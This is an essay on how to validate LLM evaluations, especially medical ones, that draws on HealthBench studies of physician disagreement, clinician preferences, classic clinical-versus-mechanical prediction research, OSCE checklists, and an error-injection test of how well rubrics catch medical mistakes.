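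Salaudeen and colleagues look for five kinds of validity: content, criterion, construct, external (whether results carry over to other settings) and consequential. Unlike Messick, they don't treat them all as parts of construct validity, because some claims satisfy certain kinds almost automatically and an evaluator can then concentrate on the ones in doubt. They also object to rejecting a benchmark because it fails to measure the broad construct in its title, when it may still support a smaller claim. Similarly, the tablets rubric is decent evidence that the chatbot gives out an emergency number, but not that the chatbot is safe.

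Salaudeen and colleagues also apply the approach to safety. An evaluator might count a model's harmful replies to requests for medical advice and conclude that the model is ready for use. That conclusion holds only as far as the count covers the range of possible harms and fits medical standards. This matters to regulators because the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that the classification may give a false sense of security if the benchmarks don't capture the risk.

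Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief that some of the same researchers wrote for policymakers, reduces the procedure to asking what somebody claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about reasoning. Neither the brief nor the longer paper gives a way to measure the gap between a test and a claim. Two careful people can follow the steps and still disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient, though they should be able to identify the step on which they disagree.

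*Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 LLM benchmarks from the proceedings of leading AI conferences to see how often their builders work to establish construct validity. Roughly half of the benchmarks test something abstract, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear and uncontested definition of it. Only half offer any justification that they measure what they should. Just 16% used statistical tests when comparing models, so some reported wins may be due to chance. 38% reuse material from earlier benchmarks or exams, which increases the risk that a model has already seen the answers.

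These figures concern different premises. The lack of statistical tests is a problem of generalisation, because readers can't tell whether a model's lead would hold on a new sample of questions. Memorised answers are a case of what Messick calls construct-irrelevant easiness. A missing definition weakens extrapolation most, since nobody can check whether a score reflects harmlessness until harmlessness is defined. The counts are mainly evidence about how well builders have justified their benchmarks. A benchmark with no definition and no statistical tests might still rank models correctly, but its users couldn't tell whether it did.

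Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for people who build benchmarks. The checklist is probably useful, but a builder can meet its requirements without having a valid benchmark. Salaudeen and colleagues say that no single checklist can settle validity, because validation continues as long as people draw new conclusions from the scores.

Psychologists have not set AI researchers a good example of how to establish construct validity. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack observes that psychologists use the term "construct validity" widely, but few test their measures against a network of predictions, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended. As a result, he writes, the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

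## Expert judgement as the reference standard

Evaluators usually test a rule check against expert judgement and count every disagreement as the check's mistake. This is fair only if the experts' judgement is good enough to serve as the standard. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rated a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, and that psychiatrist's judgement may not have been good enough. Whether the comparison is fair also depends on what the evaluator asked the experts to do, because "expert judgement" can refer to several different tasks.

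### Ratings, preferences, item marks and outcomes

Suppose a toxicologist reads two replies to the person who has taken too many tablets. Both are kind, give an emergency number and offer no diagnosis. Reply A advises the person to sleep and ring in the morning if they feel unwell. Reply B advises them to wait two hours and ring if they feel sick.

If the evaluator asks for a holistic judgement of each reply, the toxicologist fails both, because an overdose can do serious damage before any symptoms appear. If asked which reply is better, she picks B, and B's model gains a win on the leaderboard. If she marks the three-item rubric, she gives each reply 10/10. The person who follows reply A may wake up well, because they had taken fewer tablets than they feared.

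A holistic judgement comes closest to measuring adequacy, because the expert can count anything she notices against the reply. But it is hard to audit, and experts sometimes disagree. Software maintainers, for example, accepted only 68% of patches that projects had already merged. Choosing the better of two outputs is easier, and public leaderboards and some studies with lawyers use this method, but it can't show that either output is good enough. Experts can also mark each item on a rubric. These marks can be used to check an LLM grader, but they miss whatever the rubric omits. Checklists can even penalise expertise, since experienced doctors sometimes score below trainees on them.

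The work is meant to improve real outcomes, but these are often slow to arrive. One outcome is also weak evidence of how good one reply was, since people sometimes follow bad advice and come to no harm. Outcomes become informative over hundreds or thousands of cases.

### How often physicians disagree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 marks that 186 physicians had given on HealthBench, the set of health conversations and rubrics. For each mark, a physician read a conversation, a chatbot's reply and one rubric item, and marked the item met or not met. At least two physicians marked each of the 29,511 such combinations, or cases, and they disagreed in 22.5% of them. The disagreement rate was 25.8% for items about emergency referrals, which is what the tablets reply got wrong.

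The physicians marked 77% of items as met, so two people marking at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. The physicians disagreed 22.5% of the time, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.36 (1 − 0.225/0.354). Akyürek and colleagues found a kappa of 0.59 between their experts in law and finance, but their items were different, so the comparison is loose.

To find the source of the disagreement, Borgohain and Mariathas first divided up the variation in the marks. The rubric item accounted for 15.8% of it, because some items are harder to meet than others. The physician accounted for only 2.4%, so few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than their colleagues. Neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%.

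Borgohain and Mariathas interpret this remainder as physicians reacting differently to particular cases, plus inconsistency within each physician. This is probably too pessimistic, because their statistical model has no separate term for the case, so the remainder also includes real differences in whether replies meet an item. The split rate roughly separates the two. If pairs of physicians disagree 22% of the time, the variance within cases is half of that, 0.11, compared with a total variance of 0.18 for the marks. On that estimate, real differences between replies account for a little over 20% of the variation, and physicians differing over the same case account for about 60%, which is still a lot of noise for a reference standard.

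The researchers then tried to predict which cases the physicians would disagree on, mostly without success. The rubric item explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method, so rewriting a few bad items wouldn't remove much of it. Dropping the votes of the seven most unusual markers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed significantly.

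Missing information was a more promising explanation for the disagreement. Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. The markers disagreed in 13.2% of cases tagged as having no uncertainty and in 13.4% of cases where medicine itself has no clear answer. When the message lacked context or was ambiguous, they disagreed in 28.0% of cases, and the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as with no uncertainty. Perhaps a physician who reads "my chest hurts", with no age or history, has to imagine a patient, and two physicians imagine different ones.

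Evaluators could therefore reduce disagreement by writing fuller test messages, but only slightly, since the tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Real users will also keep sending vague messages, and a test without any would not measure how well a system handles them.

Some of the remaining disagreement may be chance. No physician marked the same case twice, so nobody knows how often these physicians would have contradicted themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. They repeated a diagnosis of atypia, a borderline diagnosis, only 53% of the time.

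Physicians can still serve as a reference standard. They agreed in more than three-quarters of cases, and their disagreements were concentrated on borderline replies, partly because the researchers used the same marks to measure quality. But one physician's mark is a weak standard for a single item. The disagreement also weakens a popular argument for LLM graders. HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time. This doesn't show that it is as good as a physician, because its errors may all be lenient.

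### What clinicians prefer and what they rate as safe

HealthBench's marks concern single items. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) compared clinicians' preferences with the same clinicians' ratings. Clinicians on the online platform MOOVE read two replies without knowing which models wrote them, chose the better one, and rated each from −2 to +2 on qualities such as harmlessness and accuracy. A rating of −1 or −2 means a clinically meaningful failure. The data include 26,804 choices by over 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries.

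The researchers had all the data they needed for 5,168 of the choices, including the clinician's ratings of both replies. In 46.0% of these, the clinician rated the preferred reply no higher on harmlessness than the rejected one. In 19.8%, the clinician rated it no higher on any safety-related quality. The following breakdown separates ties from cases where the clinician rated the preferred reply lower.

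| Quality | Preferred reply rated higher | Rated the same | Rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

Most of the 46.0% are ties. When clinicians saw any difference in harmlessness, they chose the safer reply about 93% of the time (54.0 out of 58.0), so the paper's title is too strong if it suggests that clinicians tend to pick dangerous replies. The ties are still a serious problem for anyone who uses preferences to measure safety, because two replies with equal ratings may both be excellent or both be dangerous, and the vote looks the same either way. Since the same person gave both the choice and the ratings, the two may also agree more than they would if different clinicians had given them.

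Elhassan and colleagues also examined what else might decide the choice by fitting statistical models that predicted preferences from different groups of features. They measured the fit on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing. Accuracy and harmlessness gave a fit of 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness, which the researchers call surface features, gave 0.588. All the features together gave only 0.731, so the two groups overlap heavily and the small difference between them means little. Completeness is also a strange thing to call a surface feature, since a reply about an overdose that doesn't mention calling an ambulance is dangerous because it is incomplete.

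The comparisons between models need more caution because the models answered different prompts. Clinicians most often preferred GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, yet they gave it failing marks for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, the highest rate of the 12 models listed. The runner-up, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a rate of 7.2%. Clinicians gave some models that accept images a set of electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity, and 86.9% of the ECG replies failed on accuracy. If a model fails 5% of text questions and half of its ECGs, and ECGs make up a fifth of its cases, its overall failure rate is 14%. A model that fails 10% of text questions and is given no ECGs looks safer, although it is worse at the task they share. GPT-OSS had no image tasks, so ECGs can't explain its 18.0% rate, but its text questions may have been harder than other models'.

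The correlations are also hard to interpret. One chart, of preference against harmlessness failures, shows a rank correlation of −0.64. If the researchers calculated it from preference strength, preferred models failed less often, which is the opposite of their argument. If they used rank numbers, with 1 for the favourite, preferred models failed more often. The strengths and failure rates listed for the 12 models support neither reading, because the ordinary correlation between them is about −0.06. Elsewhere in the paper, preference has a rank correlation of 0.62 with accuracy among shorter replies, so preferred models did better there, but only 0.01 among longer replies. With so few models and such different prompts, the safest conclusion is that a model's place on a preference leaderboard was a poor guide to its failure rate in either direction.

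### The case for rules over experts

Rules have outperformed experts before, on a task where predictions could be checked against outcomes. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 released prisoners. For each man, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as his age and previous offences, experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly more accurate than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much less accurate at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable share of cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every man.

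Burgess's method is close to a modern rubric, in which experts choose the items and somebody adds up the marks. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, believe his study was the first comparison of its kind. Meehl, who also wrote about construct validity with Cronbach, found about 20 studies for his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, that compared experts' informal judgements with a mechanical procedure, meaning an equation, a tally or anything else that always gives the same prediction from the same facts. The mechanical procedure did at least as well as the experts in every study.

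Grove, Zald and colleagues later collected 136 studies on health and human behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. Grove and Meehl report that 64 of them favoured the mechanical procedure, 64 found roughly equal accuracy, and 8 favoured the clinician. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information used in the formula and more, and in none did they have less. Experience and years of training made little difference to their accuracy.

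The strongest evidence for rule checks is that a tally of facts chosen by experts can outperform the experts themselves. When a physician disagrees with a rubric, then, an evaluator shouldn't assume that the physician is right. The HealthBench results also support this, since a program that adds up marks does so the same way every time.

But we know how the tally compared with the psychiatrists only because Burgess could check both sets of predictions against what the men did after their release. Most AI rubrics have never been tested this way. At best, their builders compare them with experts' marks or ratings, which can't show that a rubric is better than the experts. Meehl's findings are therefore no evidence for a rubric that nobody has checked against outcomes, though they are a reason not to treat experts as the final authority where outcomes exist.

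The tasks differ as well, because Burgess's psychiatrists had to predict what a man would do months later, while the toxicologist who reads "ring in the morning" can see the fault on the page. The encyclopaedia article *Paul E. Meehl* recounts that Meehl accepted a clinician should overrule a formula that predicts someone will go to the cinema if the clinician knows that person has just broken a leg. But he thought that mental health professionals rarely had such clear facts. People who judge AI outputs may have them more often, because a model can write almost anything and a rubric covers only what somebody foresaw. Burgess's parolees also couldn't improve their count by changing their pasts, whereas a developer can train a model on the rubric.

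A formula can combine experts' judgements. In 1941, Wittman published a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of its 30 items were psychiatrists' impressions of the patient, some quite speculative, and Wittman weighted the items by judgement. Of the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale had classified 90% correctly, compared with 52% for the psychiatrists' informal predictions. An AI evaluator might likewise ask clinicians how urgent a message is or how clearly a reply conveys the danger, and use a formula to combine their answers. The evaluator would need to check the formula against outcomes to show that it worked.

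Even Wittman's outcomes were partly opinions, because a staff meeting decided how far each patient had improved. Grove and Meehl suspect that this made the psychiatrists look better than they were.

They advise a clinic that doubts a formula to have somebody tally its hits and misses over a few hundred cases. The company with the overdose chatbot could try this by asking users, with their consent, whether they got treatment and how soon. It would have to allow for people who would have gone to hospital regardless of what the chatbot told them. Deaths would be too rare to count at that scale, so the company would have to use time to treatment as a proxy for survival and defend that assumption.

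### What experts know and can't write down

The opposing case starts from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". A rubric can contain only what its writers can put into words. If much of an expert's skill is tacit, meaning that the expert can use it but can't explain it, even a very long rubric will leave much of that skill out.

Nobody can list what they are unable to articulate, so the claim is hard to test directly. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, found an indirect way. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements that people had made in the ordinary course of life, such as merging code, accepting a scientific paper or upvoting a joke. From these they built 42 prediction tasks in seven fields. For each task they compared three predictors:

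- a set of programs that check the text
- the programs together with rubric items that an LLM marks
- a language model that they trained directly on the texts and people's decisions

If the trained model predicts people's choices better than the best rubric the researchers can find, the rubric is missing something in the texts that affects those choices.

They scored each predictor by how often it ranks a text that people chose above one that they didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. On upvotes for short stories on Reddit, the rubric scored 0.665 and the trained model 0.792, so the rubric captured

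$$\frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} \approx 57\%$$

of the preference that was predictable at all. By field, the written rules captured at least 85% in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Single tasks varied more, with some in coding as low as 72%.

A gap like this could come from poorly written rubrics, so Spangher and colleagues tried to rule that out. They used four different methods to search for rubric items, estimated statistically how much any undiscovered items could add, improved the wording, and tried other ways of combining the marks. They also removed cues unrelated to quality, such as the time of posting. The gap remained, but they claim only to have excluded several other explanations, not to have shown that it consists of tacit knowledge.

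This is doubtful support for the case for experts, because the researchers were predicting preference rather than adequacy. An upvote may reflect fashion, and an acceptance may reflect a prejudice that no reviewer would admit to. A rubric that left out the prejudice would score worse on their measure but be a better standard. The gap was also largest for crowd votes and smallest where a few experts had picked winners from a pool, with no gap for expert lists of the best stories. This suggests that a careful panel can put most of its shared standards into words, at least in the fields studied, which did not include medicine.

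The trained model is also a mechanical procedure in Meehl's sense, since it can give the same prediction whenever it gets the same text, so the results don't conflict with his. They are evidence that a written list can leave out things a machine can learn from examples, but they don't show that a human expert would do better than the machine. Nobody can read the trained model's items, however, so a company that used it as a safety check would have trouble explaining why a reply had failed.

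Tacit knowledge may matter more in applying rules than in writing them. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. A rubric item such as "recommends urgent care where appropriate" has the same weakness, because whoever marks it must already know when urgent care is appropriate.

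### Correcting for unreliable experts

When experts disagree at random, every rule check looks worse than it is, because no check can predict the random part. Charles Spearman worked out a correction in 1904. As *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* explains it, one divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

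Here $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between two sets of scores, for example rubric scores and expert ratings, $r_{xx}$ is the reliability of the rubric scores, and $r_{yy}$ is the reliability of the ratings. Reliability in this formula is the share of the variance in a set of scores that doesn't come from random error.

Each score can be treated as a true value plus an error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they increase the spread of each set of scores without changing the covariance, which measures how much the two sets vary together. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two spreads, so the errors shrink it, and the formula reverses the shrinkage.

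Suppose rubric scores correlate 0.45 with expert ratings, and the reliabilities are 0.90 for the rubric and 0.60 for the experts. Corrected for unreliability, the correlation is 0.45/√(0.90 × 0.60) = 0.45/0.735, or 0.61. Shared variance rises from about 20% to 37.5%. The rubric is a better measure of the experts' common view than the raw correlation suggests.

The formula also sets a ceiling. If kappa in HealthBench, about 0.36, is taken as the reliability of one physician's mark, then even a perfect measure of the physicians' common view could correlate no higher than √0.36 = 0.60 with the marks of one physician. Averaging several physicians raises the ceiling. By the standard formula, the reliability of the average of $k$ physicians is

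$$\frac{0.36k}{1 + 0.36(k-1)},$$

which comes to 0.63 for three physicians and 0.74 for five. Paying for more physicians is better than correcting afterwards, because it improves the standard itself. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had only two.

An evaluator can easily misuse the correction, because the 0.61 describes a rubric without random error and a company has to make decisions with the rubric it has. To learn how well that rubric's scores track the experts' common view, the company should correct only for the experts' unreliability, which gives 0.45/√0.60, or 0.58.

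The correction also requires accurate reliability estimates. Johnson (1950) pointed out that two supposedly equivalent forms of a test always differ a little in content. This difference lowers the correlation between the forms, and so the estimate of reliability, without lowering the test's correlation with other measures, which makes the correction too large. If the experts' reliability in the example is really 0.60 but a poor estimate puts it at 0.40, the corrected correlation rises from 0.61 to 0.75. If the estimates are low enough, the corrected correlation can exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation.

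The correction also can't deal with disagreement that isn't error. Suppose half of a panel thinks a chatbot should send every doubtful case to hospital, and the other half worries about filling emergency departments with healthy people. The formula treats their dispute as random noise around a common view that perhaps nobody on the panel holds.

The worst case is a bias that all the experts share. Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, derives the effect of errors by assuming that only the true values are correlated. That assumption is false if the physicians and the rubric both favour long replies. The physicians' agreement about length also raises their reliability, because the true value in the formula is whatever the experts have in common.

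The same numbers as before could arise even if the rubric measured only length and length had nothing to do with adequacy. In this example, adequacy accounts for 37.5% of the variance in expert ratings, length for 22.5% and random error for 40%, so the ratings' reliability is 0.60. Length accounts for 90% of the variance in rubric scores and random error for 10%, so the scores' reliability is 0.90. The correlation between the two is √(0.225 × 0.90) = 0.45, and the correction raises it to 0.61. Adding more physicians with the same taste for long replies would only make the 0.61 look more secure. Scoring padded copies of the replies would expose the fault, as would comparing the scores with patients' outcomes.

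## Medicine: checklists, rubrics and clinicians' ratings

Medical schools were comparing checklists with experts' ratings long before anyone graded chatbots with rubrics. In the OSCE, an examination made up of short simulated encounters, examiners often score each student both on a checklist and on a broader rating, which may be one overall grade or a set of scales for qualities such as communication. Researchers can therefore compare a compliance score with an expert's opinion of the same performance and ask which is the better guide to competence.

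### Experienced doctors and beginners' checklists

In 1999 Hodges and colleagues compared the OSCE scores of doctors and students at different stages of training. Mahmoud (2023), in *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings*, reports that experienced physicians scored significantly lower than residents (doctors in specialist training) and clinical clerks (students working on the wards) on the checklists, but significantly higher on the broader ratings. If experience makes doctors better, the checklists failed Messick's suggested comparison of novices with experts.

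The likely reason is that experts skip the less relevant steps. They respond to cues and reach a diagnosis sooner, while a beginner doesn't yet know which facts matter and so collects as many as he can in no particular order. If a man comes in with crushing chest pain, a student might ask about childhood illnesses and earn a mark for it, while an experienced doctor would already be arranging an ECG.

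Checklists also don't measure how well a student performs each step. Read, Bell and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* that a student who works quickly and smoothly can get the same checklist score as one who fumbles each step before getting it right.

Read and colleagues found that checklists were also less reliable than broader ratings. Twelve raters watched videos of 12 veterinary students haltering cattle, bandaging a horse, stitching skin and putting on a surgical gown and gloves. Each rater filled in a checklist and then rated six to eight broader aspects of the performance. Among six raters with experience of OSCEs, reliability was 0.76 for the checklists and 0.86 for the ratings. Among six newcomers, it was 0.42 and 0.70. Filling in the checklist first may have sharpened the ratings, so the study supports using both more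 than it supports dropping the checklist.

More recent studies have found that checklist scores and global ratings often agree. Mahmoud compared them for 71 final-year students in Riyadh and found a rank correlation of 0.858. Khan and Khan (2025), in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, compared them for 93 fourth-year students in Medina. Across 20 stations, the two scores shared 35% to 87% of their variation.

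This evidence supports checklists less strongly than it seems to. In both studies one examiner usually gave both scores, so filling in the checklist could influence the rating. Mahmoud told examiners not to add up the checklist until they had entered their ratings, but by then they had seen which steps the student missed. Each study also covered students at a single stage of training and included no experienced doctors, so neither could have reproduced the reversal Hodges and colleagues found.

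A low correlation can mislead too. In their abstract, Khan and Khan link the lowest shared variation, 35%, to history-taking, but in their results it comes from a physical examination station where students averaged 98%. When nearly everyone gets nearly every item, checklist scores hardly vary, so they can't correlate much with anything. At one history-taking station, where students' average score was only 35%, the shared variation was 85%. AI rubrics will have the same problem once models meet almost all of the items.

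Khan and Khan recommend that when the two scores agree poorly, examiners should base the decision to pass or fail a student mainly on the checklist and use the rating to help with borderline cases. A checklist mark is easier to defend when a student appeals. But poor agreement doesn't show which score is wrong, and Hodges and colleagues' result is a reason to suspect the checklist, at least for experienced doctors.

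Students also change their behaviour to suit the scoring. Mahmoud describes a study by McIlroy and colleagues in which students did better on the measure they expected, whether checklist or ratings, and worse on the other. Students expecting a checklist asked closed questions in quick succession to gather facts, while those expecting ratings asked more open questions and paid more attention to their relationship with the patient.

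### How HealthBench builds and grades its rubrics

A language model is less likely than an expert to lose marks for taking shortcuts, because it can cover every item on a checklist. The bigger danger is probably that a long answer meets the listed items and also contains a serious mistake. Researchers have tested this on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with rubrics.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how HealthBench works in *When Rubrics Fail*. Its 5,000 conversations come from 262 physicians in 60 countries, and each has its own rubric, averaging about 11 items. Physicians wrote 86% of the items, each for one particular conversation, and these can be as specific as naming the drug a patient should avoid. The rest come from a shared list of 34 general items. The builders wrote these in advance and attached each one to a conversation if at least two-thirds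 of the clinicians consulted thought it relevant.

Each item is worth from −10 to 10 points. GPT-4.1 grades each item separately, and the total is calculated with the usual formula for rubric scores.

A general item can cover mistakes that nobody foresaw, but the grader must decide what counts as, say, accurate advice. Farrow and colleagues had three LLM graders mark the same answers. GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with a kappa of 0.75 on question-specific items, but only 0.31 on general ones. Graders are more consistent on the specific items because each requires less judgement. But these items depend on what one physician thought of, and physicians often disagree even about whether a reply meets an item.

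OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional, which has 525 tasks for clinicians, such as writing notes and working through possible diagnoses. Its rubrics are much shorter, averaging about two items.

### One error at a time

To test whether these rubrics detect mistakes, Farrow and colleagues took good answers, added one medical error to each, and scored both versions with the same rubric. This is close to the experiment needed to test validity under Borsboom's causal account.

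OpenAI's 2025 model o3 answered 500 HealthBench questions. The researchers drew up 13 types of error from published studies of medical AI and revised the list with clinicians. For each answer, two models judged which types could plausibly fit, since an answer that mentions no drugs can't contain a wrong dose. Another model then edited the answer to introduce an error, without seeing the rubric. A program checked that the edit stayed within set limits, and an LLM checked that the error was present, could affect diagnosis or treatment, and read naturally. This produced 1,921 pairs of answers from 458 of the questions.

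Five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist reviewed a sample of 117 pairs, including pairs made with two other editing models. Two reviewers judged whether the error in each pair could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and they said yes in 80.3% of the 234 reviews. In one pair, the original answer suggested acetaminophen or ibuprofen for a child with an ear infection, and the edited one suggested aspirin. Both reviewers objected, because aspirin can cause a dangerous condition called Reye's syndrome in children.

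The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of pairs. They disagreed most about errors that added false confidence without contradicting the advice. For example, one edited answer about hair transplants cited an invented registry of 15,000 cases to support a statistic that was already correct. A physiotherapist thought this wouldn't change the patient's care, while a doctor thought it might persuade the patient to have the operation.

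The sample had equal numbers of each error type, but the full set didn't. Weighting each type by its share of the 1,921 pairs lowers the 80.3% only to about 79%. A more serious limitation is that the reviewers saw the edited words highlighted and had to say only whether the error *could* change care. The figure is therefore evidence that most of the errors mattered, but it doesn't measure how many a busy clinician would spot unaided.

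Farrow and colleagues summarise the scores with a measure called paired AUROC. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. The paired version compares each original answer only with its own altered copy. A pair counts as 1 if the original scores higher, ½ if the scores are equal and 0 if the altered copy scores higher, so the average is

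$$\text{paired AUROC} = P(\text{original higher}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie}).$$

A rubric that always lowered the score for the error would get 1, and one that never changed the score or changed it at random would get 0.5.

| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered copy scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
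| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

The second benchmark, *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), uses cases from online medical forums and rubrics written by a language model.

Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. On HealthBench Professional, adding a medical error left the score unchanged about nine times in ten. Frequent ties and random guessing both give an AUROC near 0.5, but they are different failures. When a HealthBench score did change, the original answer scored higher about three times in four.

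Some of that movement was noise. When the researchers graded the HealthBench answers again on another day, 13% of the pairs changed category, for example from a tie to a win. If noise raises scores as often as it lowers them, perhaps 11 points of the 31.1% are noise, and the rubrics detected about one error in five. This estimate is rough because some errors may earn points. For instance, an invented study might satisfy an item that asks for evidence.

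Rubric scores do change with cruder edits. Farrow and colleagues cite a study by Sharma in which HealthBench scores changed substantially when sentences were turned into their opposites, but far less when irrelevant material was added.

### Which errors the rubrics caught

The average combines types of error with very different results. In the table of HealthBench results below, the second column gives the share of clinical reviews in which the reviewer judged that the error could change care. The last column gives the share of altered answers for which at least two of three LLMs judged that no question-specific item concerned the error. The table leaves out failure to ask for information, which had only six pairs.

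| Injected error | Could change care | Original scored higher | Paired AUROC | No relevant item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when care is urgent | 100% | 72.8% | 0.846 | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 60.5% | 0.774 | 45% |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 94% | 56.7% | 0.761 | 47% |
| Needless urgency | 72% | 46.6% | 0.675 | 47% |
| Missing step or warning | 94% | 33.6% | 0.615 | 35% |
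| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31.3% | 0.593 | 41% |
| Overgeneralised conclusion | 67% | 20.3% | 0.552 | 64% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 19.9% | 0.541 | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 17.8% | 0.541 | 79% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 72% | 19.0% | 0.524 | 80% |
| Wrong numerical threshold | 100% | 15.8% | 0.518 | 88% |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 18.8% | 0.516 | 95% |

The rubrics were best at catching advice to wait, which was the fault in the reply about the tablets. Physicians who write rubrics can easily foresee that error. Wrong doses and thresholds are harder to foresee. An answer might mention six drugs and a blood pressure target, and the rubric's author would have to write an item for each number without knowing which ones would appear. In all 18 reviews of wrong doses and all 18 of wrong thresholds, the reviewer said the error could change care. With so few reviews, the true rates may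 be a little lower, but these are clearly serious errors, and the rubrics seldom caught them.

Farrow and colleagues conclude that coverage is the main limit on what rubrics detect, and most of their evidence supports this. Items unrelated to the error hardly distinguished the two answers (AUROC 0.508 for a single item). General items did slightly better, at 0.541, and relevant specific items reached 0.609.

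Even 0.609 is low. For missing steps and warnings, about two-thirds of the altered answers had a relevant item, but the original scored higher in only a third of pairs. Some items may have covered the right subject without checking the altered detail. For wrong doses, the researchers counted an item as relevant if it referred to the drug, but an answer with the wrong dose still meets an item such as "recommends ibuprofen". In other cases, the grader may have missed the error.

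An earlier experiment in the same paper separates the rubric's contribution from the grader's. The researchers scored 490 pairs of correct and false answers from MedHallu, a set of medical questions with plausible wrong answers. They used one general rubric and two kinds of machine-written rubric, the more specific of which drew on source text about the correct answer. Results depended heavily on the grader's capability under the general rubric, but the gap between graders narrowed under the specific rubrics because their items supplied facts that a weaker grader might not know. When the researchers removed the fact-checking items from the most specific rubrics, AUROC on the hardest false answers fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

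Simply adding items doesn't help. HealthBench questions with more items had fewer ties, but their AUROC was no higher overall. When the score changed, the original scored higher in 88% of cases for questions with 2 to 6 items, and in 68% for questions with 16 to 31. With more items, the grader has more chances to judge an item unrelated to the error differently.

A better grader helps somewhat. The researchers regraded a similar set of 2,039 pairs with two newer models, GLM 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their AUROCs were 0.619 and 0.656, compared with 0.608 for GPT-4.1 on the same set. Gemini was much better than GPT-4.1 at detecting unsupported extra diagnoses (0.780 against 0.512), so that weakness was largely specific to GPT-4.1. But the AUROC for detecting wrong thresholds stayed close to 0.54 with all three graders, and ties remained the most common result.

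Errors may be harder to detect in better answers. They were easiest to detect in answers from OpenBioLLM-70B, an older and much weaker medical model, and hardest in those from o3. The o3 answers were also more than twice as long, and errors were harder to detect in longer answers, but length explained less than half of the difference between the models.

Farrow and colleagues' experiment measures how sensitive a HealthBench score is to a known error, and the score was nearly insensitive to wrong doses and thresholds. The results don't give HealthBench's false-pass rate, because the researchers planted the errors themselves. If models rarely get doses wrong, a rubric that ignores doses will seldom pass a bad answer for that reason. Also, no one confirmed that the original answers were free of errors.

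### Targeted items and web searches

Adding an item for each type of error only partly solves the problem. Farrow and colleagues turned their 13 descriptions into negative items worth −7 points each and had GPT-4.1 apply them to the original and altered answers. The new items caught 90.6% of the invented evidence, 86.4% of the needless urgency and 61.8% of the wrong treatments, but only 30.8% of the wrong doses, 16.7% of the wrong thresholds and 2.2% of the missing steps. The items described the kind of error to look for, but the grader still needed the correct threshold to recognise a wrong one.

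Most of these items rarely flagged an original answer. The exception was the item on failing to ask for information, which GPT-4.1 applied to about 45% of the original answers.

The success in detecting invented evidence was also doubtful. The researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 altered answers with real ones published after 2024, and the grader marked 29 of the 30 as fabricated. In some cases its explanation was that a study from 2026 must be fictional because 2026 was in the future. With real studies from before 2024, it was wrong in 8 cases out of 10. So the item mostly detected citations, whether or not the studies existed. A company that used it to score its chatbot would penalise the chatbot for citing recent research.

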